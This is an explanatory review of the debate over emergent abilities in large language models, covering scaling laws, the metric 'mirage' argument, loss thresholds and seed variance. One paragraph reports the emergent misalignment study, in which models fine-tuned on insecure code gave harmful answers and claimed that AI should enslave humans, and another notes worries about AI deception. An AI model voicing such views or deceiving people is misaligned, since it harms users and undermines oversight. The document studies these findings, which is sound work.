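# Emergence in frontier AI: the debate over unpredictable capabilities

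## What emergence means and why unpredictability matters for risk

In artificial intelligence, emergence is the appearance of behaviour that a system's developers did not write into it. Discussions of the term usually start with a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). Foundation models are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and many people then adapt to different uses. The report defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and describes it as a source of both scientific excitement and anxiety about unanticipated consequences. Both reactions arise because nobody designed these abilities, so developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

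Bommasani and colleagues see the history of the field as a steady growth of such behaviour. With the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped specifying how to carry out a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples, although for hard problems experts still chose which features of a text or image the algorithm should look at. From about 2010, deep neural networks learned these features from raw data. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, could take on a new task from a description in ordinary language, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that or expected it to.

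This is emergence in the design sense. It includes every skill of a neural network, even spelling, because developers choose the data and the training procedure and leave the skills to form on their own. Much of the later argument concerns emergence in the narrower scaling sense, which refers to an ability that is absent in smaller models, appears suddenly in larger ones, and was not predicted by anyone from the smaller ones. This sense is hard to follow without knowing roughly how developers train a language model and why they thought they could predict anything about it.

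### Training, loss and scale

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data, which allows the dataset to be enormous. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion) to make the correct tokens more probable next time.

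Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For one token, it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The overall loss is the average over a large text, and lower is better.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It increases with model size and the amount of training text. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates loss or performance to compute, model size or data. The simplest is *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. This is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. If *b* were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by about 0.89. Ganguli,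 Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe only tiny deviations from such fits over several orders of magnitude, provided that developers increase model size, data and compute together. If any of the three is too small, the gains stall. Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict the part of a text that is truly random.

After pre-training, there are two common ways to get a model to do a particular task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Few-shot prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Instead, the user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word alone. A capable model continues with the French for the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is the ability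 that surprised people in GPT-3.

### From physics to language models

The scaling sense goes back to *More Is Different*, an essay about physics by Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work back up to the world. His examples are molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns inside out about thirty billion times a second, and because it spends equal time either way round, it keeps the symmetry that quantum theory requires. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flipping at a measurable rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so a chemist has to treat its left- or right-handedness as a plain fact about it. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the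 useful description changes as they get larger. Anderson noted that physicists took thirty years to explain superconductivity after they had every law they needed.

Suddenness is part of Anderson's account of emergence, but not the central part. He wrote that very large systems undergo mathematically sharp phase transitions, such as freezing, but the molecules he discussed change character gradually. He also cautioned that there might be no useful parallel between the simplest physical cases and the truly complex biological and cultural ones.

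Machine-learning researchers applied the idea of emergence to their own field anyway. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a 2021 commentary on the Stanford report, Jacob Steinhardt thought that the report's definition fitted self-organising systems better than emergence. He took emergence to be a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity, as when ice melts with rising temperature. In machine learning the quantity might be model size, and he pointed out that GPT-3's arithmetic appeared over a thirtyfold increase. A few months later, in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) still distinguished emergence from suddenness. He used "emergence" both for a lump of uranium suddenly going critical and for people gradually taking up specialised trades as their towns grow, but reserved "phase transition" for the sharp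 cases. His evidence from machine learning was four historical episodes. A follow-up, *Appendix More Is Different in Other Domains*, conceded that extrapolating from four data points was "pretty sketchy" and drew support from other sciences, above all biology, which is the kind of parallel Anderson had doubts about.

The separation ended later in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published a list of emergent abilities. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so observers could not predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Most people in the field now argue over this definition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) mentions a survey of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously as models or data grow.

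A skill can be emergent in the design sense and still fail this stricter test. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models of different sizes to act as recommendation systems, a job for which the models had almost no explicit training data. To the researchers' surprise, the models could do it, and they improved smoothly with size, in line with the general trend. Nobody had built the skill in, but it didn't appear at a particular threshold. Wei and colleagues agreed that many abilities are like this.

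### Why smooth loss allows abrupt abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, described what they saw as a paradox. Before training a large model, a developer can roughly predict its loss but not which particular things it will be able to do. They compared this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the weather on any given day.

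A model can learn a skill without a visible change in its loss curve, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a certain kind of question. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of one in a hundred to near certainty, it has fully learned the skill, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.000005.

They cite three cases from the literature as evidence. The first is three-digit addition in GPT-3. The second is the performance of Gopher, DeepMind's family of language models, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The third is a Google model that writes programs. The share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model roughly doubled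 in size, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

These cases are weaker evidence of suddenness than they look. The Gopher figures compare only two models, one more than forty times the size of the other, and a steady climb between them would also look like a jump. Going from 6% to 13% more than doubles the score, but the larger model still fails most of the time. The cases do support the more modest claim that a developer who knew the loss in advance would not have known these scores.

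Scaling laws remove much of the financial risk of building larger models because they predict how much a given investment will reduce loss, and lower loss tends to go with better performance across many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to keep building larger models for that reason, even though they couldn't foresee the consequences of deploying them. The uncertainty is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because there are no larger models to learn from.

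### Is a jump enough?

Some people who study emergence in other sciences think the AI literature has misused the word. Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, argue that a jump on a test is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They require a simpler, higher-level description that predicts what the system will do while ignoring the details underneath. For example, a physicist following every molecule in a body of water would have to track each one's position and momentum, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk properties. The properties of fluids are emergent because this shorter description exists, and it can exist without any abrupt change.

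For a language model, the underlying details are its parameters and the signals that pass between its artificial neurons. Anyone who claims emergence would then have to find a compact structure inside the network that produces the capability, and test scores cannot show that such a structure exists. As an example of a leap in performance that is not emergence, Krakauer and colleagues describe a computer program that works only once the programmer completes it by adding the final control loop.

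Krakauer and colleagues have a further reason for being stricter with language models than with water. Water molecules are simple and all alike, so any order among them comes out of their interactions, which the paper calls "knowledge-out". A language model is a "knowledge-in" system. Training adjusts its parameters one by one using a vast stock of human writing, so an impressive ability might just be structure that was already in the text. The closest thing to the evidence they want comes from OthelloGPT, a network that was trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. That result has nothing to do with scale, and they treat it as provisional. Another study found something more like a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network's predictions depend on the board representation is weak.

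The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, starts from the same gap between the parts and the whole but reaches the opposite conclusion. A single artificial neuron adds up weighted signals and passes on a result. A network of them can recognise cats, though no single neuron can, and nobody can derive that ability from a description of the neurons without training the network and looking. Havlík counts this as emergence whether the ability appeared gradually or suddenly. He argues against tying the word to scale because, if developers had only ever built very large models, nobody would have seen an ability missing from a small one, yet the abilities would still have arisen. He treats scale as one cause among several, alongside architecture, data and the course of training.

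Krakauer and colleagues withhold the word "emergence" until someone has found a simpler description, while Havlík applies it because the derivation from the parts is missing. Neither makes surprise or suddenness the test, and nor does the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025). His *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, takes novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Unpredictability and discontinuity often accompany novelty, but McKenzie says nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

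The definition of emergence matters less for risk than this might suggest. A model that can break into a computer using a huge number of memorised tricks is as dangerous as one that has an elegant internal theory of software. Havlík's point, even if it is right, does not make forecasting hopeless. As he says, physicists had laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of gases before anyone explained them through molecules. Scaling laws could be useful in the same way, even without a derivation. Meeting the stricter standard could still improve forecasts, because someone who knew the few internal variables behind an ability could watch them during training instead of waiting for test scores to change.

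### Four kinds of surprise

People say "unpredictable" of several different failures, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. It helps to keep four of them apart:

1. When a known ability arrives. Developers have the skill in mind, and probably a test for it, but misjudge the size of model or the year in which it will appear. Gopher's score on MMLU is an example.
2. Which ability arrives. Nobody had the skill on a list. In-context learning in GPT-3 was a surprise of this kind, and better curves for the existing tests would not have revealed it.
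3. An ability that is present but not yet found. The model can already do the thing, and nobody has hit on the input that brings it out.
4. An unexpected tendency. This concerns what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do.

Because models can have undiscovered abilities, "capability" needs a careful definition. It means what a model can do when well prompted or tuned, which may be much more than it does on a first attempt. Researchers call drawing out a capability "elicitation", which can involve prompts, tools or further training. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything they liked, so the game gave them access to abilities well beyond fantasy role-playing.

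The same researchers also tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, using short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for this. They worried that a general-purpose text predictor already had this biased ability, and that there must be other abilities like it.

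"Emergent misalignment" is the best-known unexpected tendency. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first circulated in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate of harmful answers was 0% for the original GPT-4o, and a version trained on secure code showed no similar effect. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on the flawed code, the rate was about 50%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after the same kind of training in four model families, including the much newer Qwen3.5.

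### The lead-time argument

Steinhardt argued in 2021 that people often cannot wait for a dangerous ability to appear before dealing with it, which is why unpredictability matters for risk. In the examples he had, a new ability took between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous. Institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology, and even in the coronavirus pandemic, an obvious emergency, governments took over a year to put a full policy response in place. A harmful ability at the fast end of his range would become widespread before a company's engineers or outside regulators could respond. He concluded that preparation has to begin before the ability exists.

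Steinhardt added that the structure of the industry makes the response slower still. Bommasani and colleagues used the word homogenisation for building many products on a few foundation models, so that a flaw in one model turns up in everything that depends on it. Google's search engine, with some 4 billion users, already relied on a foundation model when they wrote. Replacing a model so deeply embedded in the infrastructure is a large job, and Steinhardt observed that developers had not fixed even the biases they knew about.

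Serious harm comes before institutions can respond whenever *R* > *W* + *H*, where *R* is the time they need to respond, *W* is the warning time between a credible forecast of an ability and its arrival, and *H* is the time from its arrival to serious harm. If a response takes four years and harm follows the ability within one, the forecast must come at least three years ahead for institutions to respond in time. An ability that nobody foresaw has a *W* of zero. The problem is worse when users discover the ability in a model already on the market, because part of *H* has passed before anyone knows there is something to respond to.

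Even without a sudden jump, an ability that improves steadily over eighteen months will arrive before a response that takes four years, unless someone extrapolates the curve early and others act on it. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of models' output rose smoothly with model size, which made it no less of a problem. But a smooth curve makes forecasting possible, which can increase *W*.

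The argument has several other premises. One is that abilities spread fast. Steinhardt's range is a rough estimate from a handful of cases, and at its slow end, five years, an institution that takes two or three years to respond would have enough time. A timeline compiled by Ganguli and colleagues gives some support to the fast end. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in China, South Korea, Israel, the United States and Britain announced a burst of models on the same scale. Another premise is that institutions start to respond only once an ability is obvious. This is more a matter of habit than of technology, and Steinhardt proposes to change it by forecasting abilities and studying dangerous behaviours in advance. The Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues had already raised the need to forecast behaviours such as deception and strategic planning in its discussion of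 safety.

The most contestable premise is that harm follows ability quickly. For misuse, someone has to get hold of the model, want to do damage with it, and get past the target's defences. A developer can lengthen *H* by withholding a model, or shorten it by publishing the parameters. *H* also varies greatly with the ability. Steinhardt's two examples of misuse were hacking and autonomous weapons. Someone can use a hacking tool the day they obtain it, but an autonomous weapon still has to be manufactured. He also worried about deception by the systems themselves, which might cause harm sooner than either, since it would need no malicious user and could begin with the developer's own staff.

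## Three-digit addition as a sudden ability or an effect of the metric

How much warning people get of a new ability depends partly on whether abilities arrive all at once. Researchers have argued most over the example of three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. The version with about 6 billion parameters added pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the full 175-billion version 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) takes these figures from Ganguli and colleagues. The loss fell steadily from one size to the next.

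Some researchers concluded that large models acquire three-digit addition suddenly. Others think the models improved steadily and that the scoring made the improvement look sudden.

### The 2022 survey

The claim that such jumps are common in large models comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted scores against training compute, using published results rather than training new models. The results were mainly for GPT-3, Gopher, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla. They looked for tasks on which models do no better than random guessing up to some size and much better beyond it, a change they called a phase transition.

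Much of their material came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. There is no agreed cut-off for "near-random", so two co-authors labelled 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-bench tasks as emergent, 42 of them only with PaLM. It also lists 51 exam subjects from MMLU, seven tasks from individual papers and twelve techniques for prompting or training models.

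The first of the survey's curves is for arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stay close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until about 2×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) and about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for LaMDA (68 billion). At 13 billion parameters, where the survey places the start of the ability, GPT-3 still got 92% of three-digit additions wrong. Most of the improvement came between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had no model between those sizes to test.

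Word in Context is a better example of how a flat curve can mislead people. In this test, a model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected this was because it reads only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it did better than chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM did not.

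A third case is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that its makers chose to elicit wrong answers from GPT-3. GPT-3 never scored above chance on it, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model beat chance by more than 20%. The next smaller Gopher model has 7.1 billion parameters, so the improvement could have begun anywhere between those sizes, as with Gopher's MMLU score.

Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears could vary. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, even though Google had trained PaLM with less compute than either. They suggested that better data and differences in architecture might explain this. They also found that a fairly low share of arithmetic tasks showed jumps in performance, and they classed BIG-bench's "simple arithmetic"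 as improving smoothly.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

The best-known objection came a year later, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a little algebra to argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric.

Under a scaling law of the form loss = (*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one, the loss per token falls smoothly as *N* grows. Since loss is −ln *p*, the probability *p* of the correct token is e<sup>−loss</sup>, which rises smoothly towards 1. An exact-match metric counts an answer only if every token is right. If an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected score is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1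 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises.

For an answer of five tokens, the two ways of scoring compare like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the same increase from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The effect is stronger for longer answers.

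We can work backwards from GPT-3's scores to estimate how often it got each digit right. If each answer is treated as three separate digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracy of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose about 22 points in the single doubling from 6 to 13 billion parameters, then 50 points over nearly four more doublings. On this reading, GPT-3's progress per doubling slowed over the stretch where its score rose most. The figures are only illustrative, since some answers have four digits and one GPT-3 token can hold several digits. But they show that the sharp rise in score is, by itself, weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability.

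The weak assumption is that errors in different digits are independent. A model that fails to carry a one may get two digits wrong together, and this clustering makes exact-match accuracy higher than *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the assumption is false but say the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. They also acknowledge in an appendix that one of their steps is a very rough approximation.

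Small test sets also hide gradual improvement. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will produce a perfect five-digit answer about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will most likely score zero and appear unable to add. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right, whereas random guessing would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. Part of the flat stretch in such a curve can therefore come from a test too short to detect a low success rate.

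### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, and the researchers scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance, and that exact-match accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*<sup>*L*</sup> implies.

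This test covers only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so it cannot rule out a sharp change between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues add that some of the "smooth" curves are visibly uneven. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the chart for the enlarged test sets. A rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest on such an axis, although anyone using the model would notice it.

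Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query some models, so they analysed published BIG-bench results for them. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any reasonable metric. To look for jumps, they used a BIG-bench score that divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical difference between results at neighbouring model sizes. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In the hand-labelled data the number was four, and two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities. These were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

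Berti and colleagues think the automatic count's cut-off score of 100 was too strict. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would score only 8.5. That criticism of the automatic count is fair, but the hand labels do not depend on the cut-off. The 92% figure has no base rate to compare it with. If most BIG-bench tasks used these two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues can partly answer this, because BIG-bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the others. They also warn that a jump could be found by luck among some 88,000 combinations of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families.

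In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in vision models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and that vision researchers use gentler metrics. The team trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed similar jumps when the researchers counted a success only if the network classified every image in a group correctly.

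This proves that a metric can produce an apparent jump, but not that it did so for any particular language task. Schaeffer and colleagues became more careful about this over time. The first public version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The conference version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allows that others might be genuinely abrupt. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

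### What the survey had already said about metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this. The BIG-bench team had noticed that some jumps disappear under metrics that give partial credit, and Wei and colleagues warned in their 2022 survey that exact match could make many small improvements look like a jump. In the appendix, they measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. On all six, loss was already improving with size among the smaller models, whose scores were still near chance. Both sides therefore agreed that models were improving in some way even at sizes where their scores stayed flat.

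Wei's and Schaeffer's groups disagreed about how much of the jump the choice of metric explains. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks that require a written answer, using every metric BIG-bench provided, including several with partial credit, and saw the jump each time. But partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve, which weakens this evidence. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare a model's wording with a reference answer, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both rise steeply even when the error per token changes only a little.

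One of the three tasks, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, is harder to explain as an effect of the metric. Its loss bends sharply at about the model size where the score starts to rise quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss changes smoothly, so *p*<sup>*L*</sup> cannot account for the bend. Wei singled out this case in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics.

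Classification tasks raise a different difficulty. Word in Context needs a single yes or no, so *L* is 1 and there is nothing to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues instead rely on the discontinuity in multiple-choice grade, where a tiny shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. This can explain a jump on one question, but a test score is an average over many. If different questions switch from wrong to right at different model sizes, the average should still rise gradually. For the average to jump, many questions have to switch at about the same size, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

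In the survey's loss measurements for the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers at first moved together as models grew. At a certain size they separated, and the score rose. This may be because a model can get better at predicting the right kind of answer well before it can tell which answer is right, and its loss on the correct answer improves throughout. The smooth improvement in loss would then be real, but it would mostly reflect the model's ability to predict the kind of answer.

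### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Wei doubted that the smooth metric was the one to care about, even if it was available and behaved well. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Token edit distance is a particularly odd measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. By the same rule, 9999 is further from 10000 than 20000 is. The metric measures how much of the string is right, which may be an early sign that a model is learning addition, but a partly correct answer is no use to someone doing their accounts.

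Partial success is of little use in some tasks, including some that pose risks. A program that is 95% correct may not run at all, and an attacker whose plan has ten necessary steps gains little from getting nine right. For such tasks, the whole-answer score is closer to what matters, and a sharp rise in it means a sharp rise in what people can do with the model. Other tasks do reward partial success, such as translation, where a text with one clumsy phrase is still useful. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want.

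The algebra may not apply to many other tasks. In slides from Stanford (2026), the presenter questions whether many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. Addition suits the theory unusually well because each problem has one correct string and every token counts. There are many ways to write a working program or a persuasive essay, so the chance of success can't be calculated by raising a single *p* to a power.

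### Thresholds in loss

The best experimental case for real thresholds comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could train their own models, unlike most participants in the debate. They kept the data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the architecture the same throughout, and plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or compute.

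Du and colleagues trained their main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They ran every copy on twelve tests in English and Chinese. When they plotted the scores against loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if they had the same loss.

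On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on average (geometric mean). The four tests were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues think these tests are simply harder. The question format does not seem to explain the delay, because a reading-comprehension test with a layout much like MMLU's improved from the start.

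To meet the objection about metrics, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

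The Brier score improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues show that this can happen without the model learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better even though neither uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge, and the models got below it only after the loss had fallen below 2.2. Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA, and that only the largest LaMDA model had beaten the guessing baseline on the four tasks in the mirage paper. That suspicion depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled their scores.

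This is good evidence, with some limits, that a smooth metric does not always remove the threshold. Du and colleagues found a bend after which scores climb gradually, not a leap from nothing to mastery. The evidence for the bend comes from three training runs. They also trained 28 smaller models, on up to 500 billion tokens each, but all of these stayed near chance on the four tests. They did not try continuous metrics on the word problems, where exact match is most suspect. The loss value of 2.2 is specific to their data and tokenizer, so other developers cannot look for it in their own loss curves.

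Models with equal loss can also differ in ability when their training data differ. Berti and colleagues mention work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

Later studies have not settled whether sudden jumps in ability are an effect of the metric. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in the loss, without an exact-match metric. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. However, their curves pool models with different designs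 and training, and would look gradual even if each kind of model jumped at a different size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Dating an ability in advance

The mirage paper establishes that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump in the model. Exact-match scoring, widely spaced model sizes and tests with few questions can make steady improvement look like GPT-3's addition curve, and many of the 137 listed abilities may have seemed sudden for these reasons. Anyone who claims that an ability appeared suddenly now has to check a continuous metric first and confirm that it measures the skill in question.

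Stanford HAI's article on the paper went further, with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". But Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth curves for existing models, after the jumps were known. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are "still unpredictable".

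Wei had proposed the test that would settle this. Before anyone trained a large model, researchers would measure loss and accuracy on small models, use them to predict the large model's loss, and convert that prediction into an exact-match score. At the time, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but they could not predict other behaviours even from models with half the compute.

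A small error in predicting per-token accuracy can become a large error in predicting the exact-match score, which is the score people care about. Suppose a developer expects the next model to get each token right 95% of the time on a task with 20-token answers, and so forecasts an exact-match score of 36%. If per-token accuracy is actually 90%, the score will be 12%, and if it is 98%, the score will be 67%. For long tasks, a developer who knows that per-token accuracy is improving steadily may still be wrong by a whole model generation about when an ability will appear.

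Du and colleagues' loss thresholds lead to a similar conclusion. If the threshold for an ability is known, a scaling law gives the model size needed to reach it, and a small model trained for long enough can reveal the threshold with little compute. This helps developers behind the frontier. But for the model with the lowest loss, no earlier model has crossed the next threshold, and Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that further thresholds exist.

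All of these methods also need a test, and nobody had one for in-context learning. A developer could have tracked three-digit addition digit by digit from the smallest GPT-3 model upwards, because the right answers are obvious and somebody had thought to test it.

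## The same model trained from different random starts

Tracking an ability from the smallest model upwards works only if each model is typical of its size. Each point on most of the curves described so far comes from a single training run, and training involves chance. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting values and often the order of its data. Changing only the seed produces a different model with the same architecture, data and compute. GPT-3's addition scores, for example, don't show whether a second 13-billion-parameter version, trained from another seed, would have scored 8% again or 60%.

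Researchers can test whether size alone determines if a model acquires a given skill by training the same model many times with different random seeds and counting how many runs acquire it. If size alone determined the outcome, the runs at any one size would either all succeed or all fail.

### Two groups of runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used networks small enough to train hundreds of times from different random starts. The main task was to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and using hints that marked which digits belonged together. The test used 40-digit numbers, so a run passed only if it had learned a procedure that works beyond the lengths it had seen. They trained 200 runs at each size, varying the number of layers from 1 to 12 and, separately, the width of each layer.

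At the smallest sizes, every run failed. Once the networks had three layers, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the networks grew further, more runs were in the high-scoring group, and that group's scores also rose. So there was a real threshold, the minimum capacity needed for any run to learn the skill, but it was well below the size at which most runs learned it.

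Suppose that a failed run scores 0% on some test and a successful one 80%, and that the share of successful runs rises evenly over four model sizes:

| Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 8% |
| 35% | 0% | 28% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 85% | 80% | 68% |

The average rises by 20 points at each step, while the typical run goes from complete failure to success between the second and third sizes. If a developer trains one model at a size where 10% of runs succeed and a larger one at a size where 60% do, there is a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like emergence. There is a 36% chance that both fail, a 6% chance that both succeed, and a 4% chance that only the smaller one succeeds.

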